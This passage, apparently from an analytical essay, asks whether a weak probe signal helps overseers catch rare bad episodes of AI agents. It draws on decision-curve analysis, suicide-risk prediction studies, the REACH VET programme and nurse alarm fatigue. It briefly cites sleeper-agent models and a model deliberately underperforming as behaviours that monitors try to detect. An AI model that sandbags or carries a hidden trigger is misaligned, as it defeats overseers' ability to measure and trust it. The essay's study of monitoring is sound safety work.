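episodes, where 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². Because q is squared, making the bad episodes ten times rarer multiplies the required number by 100.

| Bad episodes in the first group | Episodes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| All | 193 |
| 1 in 10 | 19,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 193 million |

At 100,000 episodes a day, it would take more than five years to collect 193 million episodes for one group. A careful reviewer who read about 3,000 random episodes from the first group would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad episode. Running the same tasks in both groups, as in the paired experiments, reduces the number of episodes needed. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.95, the overseer needs a twentieth as many, but that is still almost 10 million pairs.

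Even with enough data, the result would be hard to interpret. When one episode in 1,000 is bad, the averages differ by 0.0003 standard deviations. A slight change in the mix of tasks could shift the average by several times that amount. Comparisons between models are even harder to interpret, because updating a model can change the scores of harmless episodes.

Comparing averages is most promising when a change affects most episodes, as when Anthropic's sleeper agents were told the year was 2024. A few hundred episodes could then reveal the change. But if nearly every episode is bad, a reviewer who can recognize the behaviour needs to read only one or two. The signal adds most when the behaviour is common but hard to see in the text, as when a model deliberately underperforms. A shift in the average would justify an investigation but not prove bad behaviour, since an unfamiliar kind of task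 could also cause it.

### Guiding research

Researchers often have to decide whether a signal deserves another experiment, and a false lead wastes only some time and computing. A significant result can be much stronger evidence that a signal is real than an alarm is that a single episode is bad. Suppose that one candidate signal in 20 is real, and that a test detects 80% of real signals and passes 5% of useless ones. A significant result then multiplies the odds that a signal is real by 16, from 1:19 to 16:19, which is a probability of about 46%. An alarm from the 0.58 signal multiplies the odds that an episode is bad by only about 2.

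The p-value of 0.0005 for the early forecast is a good reason to find out what the probe detects. A real signal may still be impossible to strengthen, so researchers should first do a simple test of whether this one can be, such as running agents onward many times from the same state. They could then compare the highest-scoring violations with the lowest-scoring ones, or look for an earlier or later moment at which the signal is stronger.

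### Net benefit and decision curves

Overseers may disagree about how harmful a miss is, or may not know. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed evaluating a predictor across a range of assumptions about that harm. They applied the method to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If b is the base rate and w the odds at the threshold, the net benefit of a test is

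b × TPR − (1 − b) × FPR × w.

The first term counts true positives, and the second subtracts the false positives after converting them to the same unit. In the guide's example, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer, and a test detects 40% of these cancers with a 10% false-positive rate. Its net benefit is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 1/9 = 0.03. That is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone and biopsying nobody both have a net benefit of zero at this threshold.

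A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. A useful test has to have a higher net benefit than both acting on everyone and acting on no one, which always has a net benefit of zero. The next table shows this comparison for 100,000 episodes, 2% of them bad, with both probes set to a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Threshold probability | Act on all | Act on alarms, AUROC 0.58 | Act on alarms, AUROC 0.95 |
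|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,010 | 31 | 990 |
| 2% | 0 | 21 | 980 |
| 3% | −1,031 | 11 | 970 |
| 5% | −3,158 | −10 | 948 |

An episode has a 1.98% chance of being bad if the 0.58 signal raises no alarm and a 4.04% chance if it does, so using the signal is the better choice only for threshold probabilities between those values. At a threshold probability of 5%, using it is worse than doing nothing, even though it beats chance. A full decision curve would adjust the alarm threshold along with the threshold probability. This would raise the signal's net benefit at a threshold probability of 2% from 21 to about 227, which is still only about a ninth of what perfect detection of the 2,000 bad episodes would achieve.

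Vickers and colleagues add that a predictor can do harm when its probabilities are wrong, even if it ranks patients well. Dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. They also argue that statistical significance should not decide between options. If two bus routes home have averaged 30 and 35 minutes in past trips, someone in a hurry should take the faster one even if the difference is not significant. By the same reasoning, the early forecast's tiny p-value does not make its alarms worth acting on.

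### The dispute over predicting suicide

Psychiatrists have argued for years about whether to use models whose alarms are mostly false. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 studies covering 64 models and more than 14 million people. Most of the models had good overall classification accuracy, but for most, no more than 1% of the people flagged died by suicide. The reviewers concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

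In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) concluded, in effect, that 1% could be enough. They simulated the lifetimes of US primary care patients, with two responses to a high predicted risk. One was a safety plan with follow-up telephone calls, which costs $96 a year and reduces suicide attempts by 17%. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs $1,088 and reduces them by 53%. Every flagged patient also had a $76 assessment. They counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost the health system at most $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

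With a 5% false-positive rate, the calls became cost-effective once the predictor caught 17% of attempts, and the therapy once it caught 36%. The precision required for attempts was 0.8% for the calls and 1.7% for the therapy. Halving or doubling the risk in the population hardly changed the required precision, as the formula C/(C + L) implies. But the detection rate needed for the calls rose to 34% when the risk was halved and fell to 8% when it was doubled.

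In one example, the predictor catches 25% of attempts. About 0.17% of the patients attempt suicide each year, so Bayes' rule gives a precision of 0.86%. This is high enough to justify the calls but not the therapy. In the simulation, the calls cost $107,000 per year of healthy life and the therapy $221,000. Under the normal model, the calls require an AUROC of about 0.69 and the therapy about 0.82. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.58 would catch 8.7% of attempts, about half of what the calls require.

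In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and judged only three of the studies to have a low risk of bias. A high-risk result multiplied the odds of suicide or self-harm by 6.5 to 9.9, but only 6% to 17% of people with that result went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. In the cohort studies, the algorithms classified more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk. The researchers object that under the policy Ross and colleagues simulated, many of these people would miss help that could have benefited them. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm and offering all of them effective aftercare.

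The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different patients in mind. About 16% of people discharged after treatment for self-harm harm themselves again within a year. A low-risk result, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6, would still leave the risk at about 10%. That is far above the thresholds of 0.8% and 1.7% that Ross and colleagues calculated, so a doctor should offer help whatever the prediction. In ordinary primary care, the risk is below both thresholds, and a prediction can raise the estimated risk above one of them. The comparison is rough because hospital-treated self-harm and suicide attempts are not quite the same outcome.

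Spittal and colleagues also reject using predictions to ration intensive treatment, because most of it would go to people who did not need it. But if there are too few therapists for everyone, choosing patients without a prediction would give even more of the treatment to people who did not need it. A better objection is that treatment may not help the highest-risk patients most.

Defenders endorse only some uses of predictions. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that low precision may be acceptable when the response is harmless and has other benefits. They want randomized trials of the effects of using such models and knew of none for suicide. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* similarly accepts predictions as a basis for low-risk help but not for involuntary detention. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that most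 evidence for the treatments comes from people who sought emergency care, so the benefit could be smaller for patients identified by an algorithm.

### What happened when a health service acted on the predictions

The US Veterans Health Administration has run such a programme, REACH VET, since 2017. Every month, an algorithm identifies the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted suicide risk, and clinicians review their care and contact them. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, about 6,300 of 6.3 million patients were in the high-risk group. Of the 179 patients who died by suicide, 3.4 were in that group, so the precision was 0.054% and the algorithm missed 98.1% of deaths. For suicide attempts and deaths together, the precision was 5.2%.

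REACH VET's algorithm is much stronger than the 0.58 signal. Its top 0.1% included 1.9% of deaths, while the top 0.1% ranked by the 0.58 signal would include 0.25% of bad cases. Yet even if the programme had prevented every death in the high-risk group, it would have reduced that month's suicides by only 1.9%.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues studied 173,313 patients in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021). People often enter the high-risk group after a crisis and would tend to improve anyway, so the researchers compared changes in that group with changes among patients just below the cutoff, before and after the programme began. They found more new safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions and a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt, but no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy followed patients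 for up to 24 months in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (2025) and again found no effect on deaths. At 24 months, the estimated suicide rate was 8% lower with the programme, but the 95% interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, and they had 266,246 observations.

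The evidence therefore suggests that a response that requires few resources can have some benefit even when most alarms are false. It cannot show whether the programme saves lives, because the outcome is so rare.

### How alarms affect the people who receive them

False alarms also do harm by changing how people treat later alarms. In adult intensive care, devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% require no action, according to research summarized in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms, for example by silencing them without checking the cause. After receiving a manual on managing alarms, they still responded ineffectively to 53%.

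*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found that nurses' average alarm-fatigue score was 27.6 when fewer than 30% of alarms were non-actionable and 35.4 when more than 70% were. The survey was done at one point in time, so other differences between the wards could partly explain the result.

Even slight reviewer fatigue can cancel the benefit of adding alarms from a weak signal. Suppose a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half of the bad episodes at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding independent alarms from the 0.58 signal at the same false-alarm rate raises detection from 50% to 51% and almost doubles the number of false alarms. If the extra alarms tire reviewers enough that they mishandle 2% more of the true alarms, the team is no better off. Using the signal to reorder the existing queue avoids this problem because it adds no alarms.

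The absence of an alarm can also mislead people. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes critics' worry that clinicians who do not know how many cases a model misses will take a low-risk result as reassurance and deny treatment to people who need it. This could harm many people, since *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* cites meta-analyses in which nearly half of the patients who died by suicide had been classified as low risk. These figures do not show how often that label led a clinician to withhold care.

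The 0.58 signal misses nearly all bad episodes. If reviewers checked unflagged episodes even slightly less carefully because of it, they could easily miss more bad episodes than the alarms helped them find. A dashboard should therefore not label unflagged episodes "safe" or "cleared".
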